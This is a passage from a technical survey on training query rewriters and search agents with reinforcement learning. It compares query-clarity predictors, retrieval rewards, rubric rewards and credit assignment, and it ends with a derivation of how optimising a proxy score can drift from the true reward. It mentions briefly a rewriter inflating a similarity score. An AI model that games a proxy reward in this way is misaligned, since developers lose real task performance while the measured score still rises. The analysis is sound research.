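$$0.50\log_2\tfrac{0.50}{0.50} + 0.30\log_2\tfrac{0.30}{0.25} + 0.20\log_2\tfrac{0.20}{0.25} \approx 0 + 0.079 - 0.064 \approx 0.015 \text{ bits}$$

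Swapping the figures for "bank" and "dog" in the specific query also gives 0.45 bits. A query about dogs would therefore score just as well as one about lending rates, even if the user wanted to know about lending rates.

In a real collection, a query about changes in the prime lending rate had a clarity score of 2.85 bits, and "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37. The word "bank" contributed most to the first score, although the query doesn't contain it. Adding a word can raise or lower the score. "Railroad train" scored 1.46, and adding "caboose" raised that to 2.43, while adding "dog" instead lowered it to 0.33.

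### Clarity and search results in 2002

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared clarity with average precision, which is high when the relevant documents are near the top of the results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the queries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On five sets of 50 or 100 queries, clarity's correlation with average precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. The average rarity of the query's words, which takes much less computation, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.47 and correlated more strongly than clarity on one of the five sets.

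These correlations are high enough to help a search engine decide which users may need assistance. But each query in these sets was about a different subject, whereas a rewriter has to choose among wordings of the same question.

### Clarity in the Active Question Answering study

Buck and colleagues calculated clarity for their *Jeopardy!* validation clues and the rewrites of them, treating the snippets for each clue as one document, so the table gives validation scores for the single top rewrite.

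| Question given to BiDAF | Clarity | Answer F1, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clue | – | 37.9 |
| Fluent rewrite before reinforcement learning | Lower than the clue's | 32.2 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | Little changed from the clue's | 38.2 |

Clarity was a better warning sign than fluency because it decreased with the fluent warm-start rewrites that led to the worst answers. One likely reason is that these rewrites dropped distinctive words such as "gandhi", leaving questions that could match the snippets of many other clues.

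Buck and colleagues measured clarity on the validation clues, where F1 rose only 0.3 points over the unaltered clue, so a nearly unchanged clarity score is about right. The absence of a larger rise in clarity is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the 2.2-point F1 gain was on the test set.

Clarity probably also misses some improvements in this system. It measures how well a question singles out one subject from the whole collection, but BiDAF received the right snippets whatever the rewrite said. A rewrite could therefore make BiDAF end its answer in the right place without raising clarity.

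The paper's results section says that rewriting "does not affect query clarity much", while its discussion says that the trained rewriter focuses on query-specific terms, with "high query clarity" in brackets. The two statements are compatible if the discussion compares the trained rewriter with the warm start, since reinforcement learning brought clarity back to roughly the level of the original clues. The results don't show a substantial rise above that level.

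### The sub-query with the best prediction

The same study includes a more direct test of prediction. One of its baselines deletes words from the clue, rather than generating new text, and keeps the shortened version that a predictor rates highest. This baseline follows a method that Kumaran and Carvalho published in 2009 for shortening long search queries.

The program lists every sub-query of three to six words, which gives 98 for the seven-word Gandhi clue. For each pair of words in a sub-query, it calculates mutual information, a measure of how strongly the presence of one word is associated with the presence of the other across a set of snippets. It then finds the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects all the words without a loop, and averages the links' values. If three words have pairwise values of 3, 2 and 1, the tree consists of the links valued at 3 and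 2, and the sub-query scores 2.5. A high score means the words tend to belong to the same subject.

The highest-scoring sub-query gave a test F1 of 29.0, compared with 34.6 for the unaltered clue and 31.0 for the fluent warm-start rewrites. In one clue, the people of a nation also known as Nippon wrote with a brush, so painting became their preferred form of artistic expression. BiDAF correctly answered "japan" when given the full clue, but answered "julian" when given the chosen sub-query, "nippon brush preferred".

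Mutual information often failed to rank a useful sub-query first, even though there were useful ones among its top candidates. When a trained selector chose among the answers to the 20 highest-scoring sub-queries, F1 rose to 42.8, almost the same as for 20 warm-start rewrites. Buck and colleagues also report that always picking the best answer would have given an F1 close to 58, with similar figures for the different sources of rewrites.

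Part of the loss may come simply from shortening the clues, since BiDAF had trained on clues averaging nearly ten words and no sub-query had more than six. Choosing sub-queries by mutual information worked worse than leaving the clue unchanged, but Buck and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen sub-queries, so we can't tell whether it was better than chance.

### Neural search and generated answers

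The early predictors were designed for search engines that match words. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) tested newer predictors on several collections and search systems. One uses the spread of the scores that a search engine gives its top documents, on the theory that a good query separates relevant documents from the rest. The paper compared this predictor with nDCG, a ranking score that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

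On a collection of news and government documents, this predictor had a 0.41 correlation with the nDCG of BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. On web passages the correlation was −0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero. On the same passages, the predictor had a 0.40 correlation with the nDCG of SPLADE, a neural system that adds related words to queries and documents. Chifu and colleagues calculated the predictor from BM25's results in all three cases, yet on the web passages it predicted SPLADE's success better than BM25's. A developer can't assume that a predictor validated on one collection will work on another.

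Predicting the quality of a generated answer is harder still, because a relevant document doesn't always help. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a language model asked who has won the most NBA MVP awards. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any documents, but got it wrong when given a relevant passage that mentioned a record six awards without naming the player.

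In tests on 3,610 questions with three search systems, the correlations between five predictors and answer F1 ranged from −0.13 to 0.30, and no predictor was best for all three systems. Combining predictors, including measures of how readable and how surprising the documents were, gave correlations of about 0.29 to 0.33. Adding the language model's confidence in its finished answer raised them to between 0.37 and 0.40, but this requires the system to generate the answer first, which is work the prediction was supposed to save.

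Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict how much retrieved passages would improve an answer compared with using none. Predictors based only on the question and the collection mostly had correlations of 0 to 0.1 with the actual improvement. Those based on the search engine's scores mostly reached 0.1 to 0.2. A model that read the question and passages, and was trained on 24,000 questions to predict the improvement, reached up to 0.50. When the model could also read the answers written with and without the passages, the correlations were 0.45 to 0.89. Much of the better prediction therefore came from training on the outcome, which requires reference answers.

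The evidence closest to a trained rewriter comes from Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Am I on the Right Track?* They studied Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two language models trained by reinforcement learning to write search queries while working out an answer. The predicted quality of a model's first query correlated with the F1 of its final answer at between 0.01 and 0.25, depending on the model, search system and predictor. The paper still suggests predicted query quality as a possible training reward.

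### Comparing rewrites of the same question

Even a much higher correlation across different questions would not show that a predictor makes a good reward. Some questions are easier however people word them, and a predictor can correlate well with performance by recognising easy subjects. This doesn't help with choosing among rewrites of one question, which all share its subject, and group-relative training compares only such rewrites.

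In 2002, Cronen-Townsend and colleagues had data to check this. Six research groups had written queries for 50 topics, with about 36 distinct versions per topic.

| Predictor | Correlation across all 1,804 queries | Average correlation within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Average rarity of the words | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Clarity's correlation was more than a third lower within topics than across them, and for a few topics it was negative. Word rarity was useless as a predictor across topics but almost as good as clarity within them. A predictor's success across topics is therefore a poor guide to its success within them, and vice versa.

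One of the topics was the financial health of the telephone company MCI. In one query, someone, or more likely a program, had expanded the name into "Multiport Communications Interface". This query had high clarity because it pointed to a specific subject, but its average precision was zero. The query "MCI's profit" had low clarity but worked well. A rewriter can make the same mistake by replacing an ambiguous word with a precise but wrong one.

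Predictors also have less information to tell apart two rewrites of one question, because the rewrites may retrieve many of the same documents. Unrelated questions retrieve different documents, with different vocabularies and patterns of scores. Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026), in *Breaking Flat*, make the same argument about comparing several search systems on a single query. They found that predicting the best system for a query was considerably harder than predicting which queries a system would handle well. They didn't test rewrites, but the problem of overlapping results is the same.

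*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) tested rewrites of 56 queries, using GPT-4o to produce 30 variants of each with six rewriting methods. For every variant, a language model wrote an answer from the top five documents. The answer score measured how many of the facts listed by human assessors the answer contained. The table gives correlations across variants of the same query.

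| Predictor | BM25: nDCG | BM25: answer | Neural search: nDCG | Neural search: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spread of document scores | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Average rarity of the words | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.16 |

Query clarity barely predicted the quality of either rankings or answers. The spread of document scores predicted ranking quality but not answer quality in neural search, while with BM25 it predicted answer quality but not ranking quality.

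The link between rare words and better answers may have little to do with search. Some rewriting methods add explanations or an invented passage to the query, and the model that writes the answer receives this text along with the documents. A variant could therefore improve the answer by supplying information directly, even if it retrieves worse documents.

Arabzadeh and colleagues also used each predictor to choose one variant per query. The variants chosen by clarity gave better answers than the original queries, but most of that improvement could have come from rewriting rather than from the choice of variant. A fairer comparison is with the single rewriting method that did best on average.

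| Query used | Answer score, BM25 | Answer score, neural search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Variant with the highest clarity | 0.333 | 0.390 |
| Best single rewriting method | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Variant with the highest average word rarity | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Best variant, chosen with knowledge of the answer scores | 0.511 | 0.533 |

Choosing by clarity worked worse than using the same rewriting method every time. Choosing by word rarity matched that method with BM25 and did slightly better with neural search. The best of the 25 predictors reached 0.398 with BM25 and 0.421 with neural search, though these scores are probably too high because the best was picked from so many predictors on only 56 queries. Even so, the best predictors achieved only about half of the possible gain over the original query with BM25, and less than a third with neural search.

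## Rewarding good retrieval, and whether better answers follow

Query clarity and similar measures predict how well a search will go. A developer who knows which documents are relevant can instead run the search and score the results. Because retrieval comes just before answering, these scores seem a natural addition to the reward, and many recent training methods include them. Adding them improved answers in some experiments, but in others answers stayed the same or got worse.

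### Three scores for one ranked list

Suppose a collection contains two passages that are relevant to a query, and a search ranks them second and fifth.

Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results. Here Recall@3 is 1/2 and Recall@5 is 1. The reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, and here it is 1/2. MRR is the average reciprocal rank over many queries.

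nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each relevant passage at rank $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$. Dividing the total by what the best possible order would earn puts the score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDCG@}5 = \frac{1/\log_2 3 + 1/\log_2 6}{1/\log_2 2 + 1/\log_2 3} \approx \frac{0.63 + 0.39}{1 + 0.63} \approx 0.62$$

The scores react differently when the two passages move.

| Ranks of the relevant passages | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 |
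|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same nDCG but suit different questions. If a question requires both passages, a model that reads five results can answer it only from the top row's list. If either passage is enough, the bottom row's list is slightly better.

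Many question sets don't label the relevant passages, so researchers often check whether a retrieved passage contains the reference answer. This is easy to do, but Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that the answer's words can also occur in an unrelated passage. Some papers use "recall" to mean that at least one retrieved passage contains the answer, and others use it for the share of labelled documents found, so their figures are often not comparable.

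### Finding the passage and answering correctly

Let $s$ be the share of questions for which the search finds the necessary evidence. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy of the answers to those questions and $a_0$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

If $s$ rises by $\Delta s$ while $a_1$ and $a_0$ stay the same, accuracy rises by $\Delta s\,(a_1 - a_0)$. With $a_1 = 0.6$ and $a_0 = 0.2$, finding the evidence for five more questions in a hundred gives only two more correct answers. The rate $a_0$ is usually above zero because a language model may be able to answer from its training alone, and $a_1$ is below 1 because the model may take the wrong answer from the passage.

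*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) indicates how large $a_0$ can be. Jin and colleagues trained search agents, which are language models that write a query, read the results and decide whether to search again before answering. Because a search agent both rewrites queries and writes the answer, training can change how it reads as well as how it searches. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four search engines and tested each version on seven question sets.

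| Search engine | Average recall | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| E5 (matching by meaning), approximate search | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| E5, exact search | 0.304 | 0.430 |

Better search engines were associated with better answers on average. But the agent that received random passages soon stopped searching and still answered 24.1% of questions correctly. On a single question set, the search engine with higher recall can also lead to less accurate answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, BM25 had higher recall than E5 with exact search (0.216 against 0.198) but lower exact match (0.370 against 0.382).

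The opposite failure, in which the agent finds the answer but doesn't give it, is also common. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first trained a 3-billion-parameter agent only to retrieve text that contained the answer. It did so for 62.6% of questions, but its answer was an exact match for only 29.2%. For at least 33% of questions, the agent retrieved the answer but failed to give it in the expected form. Further training on exact match raised the share of exact matches to 40.3%, while recall rose only to 64.5%. By the formula above, the extra recall can account for at most 2 of those 11 points. The rest must come from better use of the text or better answers from memory.

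### A bonus paid only for wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a bonus for good retrieval helps an agent learn. Their reward combines the correctness of the answer with two smaller terms. The format term, $\lambda_f$, is for using the markers that start a search or give an answer. The retrieval term, $\lambda_r$, is for retrieving a passage that contains the reference answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, valid format} \\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{correct answer, invalid format} \\ \lambda_f+\lambda_r & \text{wrong answer, valid format, answer in the passages} \\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, valid format, answer not in the passages} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, invalid format} \end{cases}$$

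With $\lambda_f = 0.2$ and $\lambda_r = 0.1$, the five rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The retrieval bonus is meant to let the agent learn from failed attempts. It doesn't encourage better searching on questions the agent already answers correctly, because a correct answer in a valid format gets 1 whether the agent found it by searching or remembered it.

GRPO can magnify this small bonus. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question, all validly formatted but wrong, and two of them retrieved the answer. The rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong.

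The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets. All the models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and both columns include the format term.

| Model and training method | Without the retrieval bonus | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered scores most for the 3B model under PPO, where exact match fell on all seven sets. Under GRPO, the changes were small and went in both directions, so they could easily be noise. Jin and colleagues also tried larger values of $\lambda_r$, which made the results worse.

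They suggest that the answer reward already teaches the agent to search well, because finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely. Rewarding matching text as well may then push the agent away from search habits that lead to better answers. This is plausible, but the comparison covers exact match and not recall, so it doesn't show whether the bonus failed to improve retrieval or improved it without improving the answers.

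The format term, by contrast, raised average exact match on the 3B base model from 0.303 to 0.389 under PPO and from 0.312 to 0.382 under GRPO. It helped in five of six comparisons with base models, but in only three of six with models already trained to follow instructions, where the average change was close to zero. These results are more mixed than Jin and colleagues' claim that the term helps consistently.

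A base model often leaves out the search markers, and without them the agent gets no passages. Rewarding the format therefore teaches the agent a necessary step that it would otherwise discover only by chance. An agent that already writes valid searches has less to gain from a reward for good searches, because the answer reward also reinforces them.

### Groups that teach nothing

There is nevertheless a strong argument for rewarding intermediate steps. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and such groups are common on hard questions. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of such a group is

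$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the probability that all attempts succeed or all fail is $0.1^8 + 0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.92, and at 50% it is under 0.01. The model therefore learns least often from the questions it most needs to learn. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers the probability at $p = 0.1$ from 0.43 to 0.19, but it also doubles the computation needed to generate and score attempts.

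A graded retrieval score can distinguish between rewrites that a right-or-wrong score treats the same. If none of eight rewrites puts the right passage in the top ten, but one puts it 12th and the others put it below 50th, a graded score lets training reinforce the best one.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* measures how often this matters for a query rewriter. The Vanguard researchers had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model write eight rewrites for each question and scored the same retrieved passages with several rewards. A binary reward for getting a passage with the answer into the top results differed among the eight rewrites for only 6.5% of questions.

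The formula would give a higher figure if every question were about equally hard. With a success rate of 80% on every question, 83% of groups would contain both successes and failures. Success must therefore depend mostly on the question, with its eight rewrites usually all succeeding or all failing.

The paper also reports that all eight rewrites failed in 18.3% of groups. If the two figures describe the same conditions, all eight succeeded in about 75%. Most of the uninformative groups would then come from questions that the rewriter already handled well. In those groups, a graded reward would mainly distinguish good rewrites from slightly better ones, which is useful but doesn't help with the hard questions that the argument is about.

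### An expert's rubric for the rewrite

The researchers tried two ways of making the reward more informative, one of which was a graded retrieval score that rises when more passages containing the answer appear near the top of the results. They multiplied this score by penalties for dropping the question's important words and for untidy formatting.

The other added a rubric based on experts' judgements of about 100 rewrites, after a check that it agreed with those experts. A language model gives each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria:

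| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps what the user wants to know | 0.35 |
| Keeps or clarifies the important names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Adds specific, distinguishing words without padding | 0.25 |
| Is a single clean query | 0.15 |

The program halves each score and takes the weighted sum. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 2 and 2 gets $0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.875$. The final reward combines this rubric score with the graded retrieval score, giving the rubric 15%, 30% or 45% of the weight.

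The researchers trained the rewriter on 79,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and tested it on 9,000 others. Recall here means that a retrieved passage contains the answer.

| Rewriter | Groups with differing rewards | Recall@3 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9 | 83.3 |
| Prompted with examples, no training | – | 67.9 | 80.6 |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0 | 80.8 |
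| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9 | 82.0 |
| Graded retrieval reward and rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0 | 83.9 |

The graded retrieval reward gave the rewriter more than six times as many informative groups as the binary one, but the trained rewriter still did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric barely changed the number of informative groups but raised Recall@3 by about two points. More frequent updates therefore don't help much unless they also move the rewriter in a useful direction.

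The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over a rewriter trained with the binary reward, which did worse than no rewriting. The gain over the original question is 2.1 points. The binary and graded runs also differed in more than the reward, because training replaced uninformative groups with new samples only when the reward was graded. Both graded rewards used the same procedure, so comparing them gives a more reliable estimate of the rubric's contribution.

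The rubric also made the rewriter less dependent on the number of results used in training. When tested on the top three results, rewriters trained on the top ten had lower recall than those trained on the top three, by 2.96 points without the rubric and by 0.06 to 0.42 points with it. A reward computed from the top ten results does little to teach a rewriter to get the passage into the top three, whereas the rubric scores the query itself. The rubric made little difference when rewriters trained on the top three were tested on the top ten, where all versions lost 0.8 to 1.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

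To test whether answers also improved, the researchers gave the retrieved passages to a fixed language model and had two other models rate its answers from 1 to 10. For rewriters trained on the top three results, the average rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, rose from 0.743 with the graded retrieval reward to about 0.755 with the rubric. For the top ten, it rose from 0.753 to between 0.759 and 0.762. Both judges rated answers higher with the rubric in every comparison, but the gain is only about a tenth of a point on the original scale. The researchers give no ratings for answers based on the original question or the binary reward, so their results don't establish that rewriting improved the answers.

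### Credit for the search that found the evidence

A search agent may write several queries before it answers, and a single score for the whole attempt gives useful and useless queries equal credit. Huang and colleagues tested whether more precise credit helps. They built 14,000 questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded the facts and passages needed to answer each one.

In the paper's example, the question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The agent needs the king's name (Naratheinkha), his father's name (Narathu) and the father's dynasty (Pagan). Coverage is the share of these facts for which the agent has retrieved evidence. One search found the first and third facts, so coverage was 2/3.

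Huang and colleagues added coverage to the training of a 4-billion-parameter agent in two ways. In the simpler version, the reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = F_{1,i} + 0.25 \times \text{coverage}_i$$

and everything the agent wrote in that attempt shares the resulting advantage. In the other version, answer F1 alone sets the shared advantage, and an extra term applies only to the words of each query. That term compares how much new evidence the query found with what the agent's other attempts at the same question found at the same step. Retrieving the same passage again earns nothing.

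| Training reward | Average answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.25 |
| Coverage bonus for the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Coverage credit for each query | 54.34 |

These averages cover 3,197 questions from seven sets. The gain from crediting individual queries was larger, at 4.81 points, on questions that need several pieces of evidence.

The credit has to go to the right query, as Huang and colleagues showed by randomly exchanging credits among different attempts at the same question. This kept the sizes of the credits but broke their link with what each query had found, and average F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22. When the credit was for retrieving the answer's words instead of covering the facts, shuffling lowered F1 to 50.39, which is worse than training on the answer alone.

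A stricter measure of progress didn't work better. In one variant, the agent got credit for a fact only after finding the facts it depends on, so the search in the Burmese example would score 1/3. With credit for each query, this variant reached an F1 of 52.96, compared with 54.34 for simple coverage.

Another test suggests that precise credit is valuable even when the answer reward is already informative. Using retrieval credit only in groups with differing answer scores gave an F1 of 54.02, almost the full gain. Using it only in tied groups gave 52.07, though this should have kept most of the benefit if retrieval credit helps mainly because answer scores are often tied. The comparison isn't perfect, because both restrictions also reduce the total amount of credit.

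Huang and colleagues checked whether the agent was finding more evidence or using it better. On 1,200 separate constructed questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the average number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. At a given coverage, the new agent did not answer consistently better than the agent trained on answers alone. In the earlier formula, $s$ rose while $a_1$ and $a_0$ stayed about the same. Complete coverage remained rare, rising from 142 to 167 of the 1,200 questions.

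### Training on recall and answers together or in turn

Another approach gives retrieval and answers equal weight. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, use the average of exact match and recall, where recall is the share of the labelled documents that the agent found:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{EM}} + R_{\text{Recall}}}{2}$$

An agent that finds half of the documents and answers wrongly gets 0.25 instead of zero. But the formula gives the same score, 0.5, to a correct answer with none of the documents and a wrong answer with all of them. Jin and colleagues' reward avoids this tie because a correct answer in a valid format always scores higher than a wrong one.

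Goel and colleagues compared their agent with Search-R1, which learns from exact match alone. Even before they added synthetic questions, their agent did much better. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that need several documents, it reached 72.1% recall and 0.441 exact match, compared with 56.3% and 0.298 for Search-R1.

However, they also changed the training algorithm, including the limits on each update, so the new reward may account for only part of the gain. Some of the gain clearly has another source, because with eight attempts per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose from 0.586 to 0.663 even though recall fell from 90.4% to 88.2%.

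Wang and colleagues tested an equal mixture of exact match and a simpler form of recall, which is 1 if any retrieved text contains the answer. They compared this mixture with training first on recall and then on exact match.

| Training of the 3B agent | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 0.336 |
| Recall and exact match together | 0.350 |
| Recall first, then exact match | 0.363 |

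Their 7B agent also improved with two-stage training, from 0.396 to 0.418. They designed the first stage after finding that agents trained only on answers often didn't search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. At least one of these faults occurred in 23.4% of the 3B agent's attempts, and in 7.0% after both stages.

Penalising the faults directly was less effective. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the first-stage reward for any attempt that contained a fault, average exact match after both stages was 0.347 instead of 0.363. The penalty made the agent's behaviour more stable but seems to have limited how much evidence it found.

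During the first stage, recall kept rising as the agent trained on it, but exact match rose for only about 50 steps and then dropped sharply. The reward at this stage does not depend on the answer, so nothing stops the agent from losing its ability to give one. Wang and colleagues therefore switch to the second stage just before exact match falls. When they switched later, the agent needed much more training to recover and learned less steadily.

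### Rewards based on rank and similarity

Conversational search rewriters often use the rank of the right passage as their reward. Standard ranking scores work poorly as rewards because they usually ignore everything below a cutoff. *ConvSearch-R1* (2025) reports that directly rewarding MRR or nDCG over the top three results gave too little signal for effective learning, and it turns the rank into a smoother reward instead.

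Coelho and colleagues use the same method, called rank-incentive reward shaping. The reward falls steadily from 2 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 10, then from about 1 to 0 between ranks 11 and 100, and stays at 0 beyond rank 100.

| Change in the passage's rank | Change in reciprocal rank | Change in shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 40 | +0.005 | about +0.11 |
| From 10 to 9 | +0.011 | +0.11 |
| From 2 to 1 | +0.5 | +0.11 |

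Early in training, when most rewrites leave the passage far down the list, this reward gives the rewriter something to improve. But the reward for moving a passage from 50th to 40th is about the same as for moving it from second to first, and a model that reads only the top five results gains nothing from the move to 40th.

The shaped reward still led to large improvements at the top of the list, including the rise in MRR on TopiOCQA described earlier. Recall@10 for the same multi-step rewriter rose from 34.7 to 59.6. Coelho and colleagues didn't measure answer quality, so it is unclear how much a question-answering system would gain.

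*When should I search more* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to complex questions that a rewriter may split into several queries. A program merges the results and scores each relevant document by its rank, giving less weight to each further one. In the first stage of training, the reward is the best score that any combination of the queries achieves. This encourages the rewriter to explore, but an extra query can never lower the reward, even if it would add irrelevant results when the rewriter is used. On TopiOCQA with BM25, the system reached a Recall@10 of 62.6, against 60.8 for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. The system also differs in how it merges results and selects training questions, so this small gain can't be attributed to the shaped reward alone.

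Similarity between a query and the right document gives an even smoother reward, because almost any change in wording alters it. But it doesn't account for competing documents, which let the image-search rewriter described earlier inflate its score.

*Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly. Its model rewrites documents instead of queries, but the choice of reward is the same. The ranking reward is the change in nDCG@5 when a new version of a document replaces the old one. Each reward was tested on three sets of code, with and without "negative" queries, which the document should not match.

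| Reward | nDCG@5 without negative queries | nDCG@5 with them |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Ranking | 76.0 | 77.3 |

The untrained model scored 75.1, so all four rewards helped. Ranking did better than similarity only when the reward included negative queries. The differences are small, but they suggest that a reward should penalise false matches as well as encourage correct ones. Uzan and colleagues note that ranking rewards are sparse, since many rewrites leave the order unchanged. Even so, a ranking reward gave the best result here.

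### What decides whether a retrieval bonus helps

A retrieval bonus can improve answers only if it changes what the system finds. In the rubric experiment, the graded reward scored retrieval directly, but recall was no higher than with the original questions. Making the reward larger or more frequent won't fix this if it doesn't indicate which change to the query would help.

The evidence must also be something the answering model needs and can use. For a famous fact that the model already knows, $a_1 - a_0$ may be close to zero, so even a large rise in recall adds few correct answers. The difference should be greatest for questions that combine several obscure facts, where Huang and colleagues found the larger gains. A passage that merely contains the answer's words raises measured recall but may not help the model answer.

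The bonus must not weaken the ability to answer either. This is a risk for search agents because the same parameters control both searching and answering, and Wang and colleagues' agent lost accuracy this way. A retrieval reward is less risky for a separate rewriter with a fixed downstream system, because training the rewriter can't weaken that system's ability to answer. The rewriter can still send it worse passages.

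These conditions don't fully explain why Jin and colleagues' result was negative and Huang and colleagues' was positive. Both groups gave the whole attempt a bonus for retrieving the answer's words. Huang and colleagues found that this helped, although less than crediting the individual query. They also gave the bonus when the answer was correct, trained a model that could already follow instructions, and used training questions that more often required several searches. Jin and colleagues gave the bonus only after wrong answers and trained base models. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference in results.

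## Why a correlation seen before training can fail during it

BLEU, fluency, query clarity and retrieval scores correlated with better results in some comparisons but not in others. A correlation describes a particular set of rewrites, and training changes that set. A short calculation shows how a proxy can track answer quality closely before training and still mislead the rewriter during it.

### How fast one score moves another

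Take a single question. Let $\pi_0(q)$ be the probability that the untrained rewriter produces rewrite $q$, let $P(q)$ be the rewrite's proxy score, and let $T(q)$ be its true reward, meaning the result the developer actually wants, such as a correct answer. Suppose that training on $P$ multiplies each rewrite's probability by $e^{\lambda P(q)}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

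$$\pi_\lambda(q) = \frac{\pi_0(q)\,e^{\lambda P(q)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_q \pi_0(q)\,e^{\lambda P(q)}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how hard training has pushed. It is 0 for the untrained rewriter, and as it grows, rewrites with high proxy scores crowd out the rest. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(q) = P(q) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[P]$$

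so a rewrite gains probability whenever its proxy score is above the current average. The mean true reward therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[T] = \sum_q T(q)\,\pi_\lambda(q)\big(P(q) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[P]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[PT] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[P]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[T] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(P, T)$$

The covariance is positive when rewrites with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average true rewards. It has the same sign as the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The subscript means that the covariance is taken over the rewrites the rewriter produces at that point in training, so a correlation measured before training gives only the slope at $\lambda = 0$.

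Replacing $T$ with $P$ in the formula gives the variance of $P$, which is never negative. The proxy score therefore keeps rising whether or not the answers improve.

With many questions, the overall rate is the within-question covariance averaged over all questions. For query clarity, the correlation that matters for training is therefore the one among wordings of the same topic, which Cronen-Townsend and colleagues found to be weaker.

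The KL penalty determines $\lambda$. For any rewriter $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(1/\beta) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{1/\beta})$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_{1/\beta}$. The best rewriter under the penalty is therefore the one above with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles $\lambda$.

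This is an idealisation, because a real rewriter uses the same parameters for every question and so can't adjust each rewrite's probability separately. It also learns from a limited number of samples and usually stops before reaching the optimum. For a small step of plain gradient ascent on the mean proxy score $J_P$, the change in the mean true reward $J_T$ is proportional to $\nabla J_P \cdot \nabla J_T$, which depends on the network as well as on the scores.

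### Three kinds of rewrite

Suppose that a rewriter produces three kinds of rewrite, and that the proxy is a fluency score.

| Rewrite | Starting share | Proxy $P$ | True reward $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
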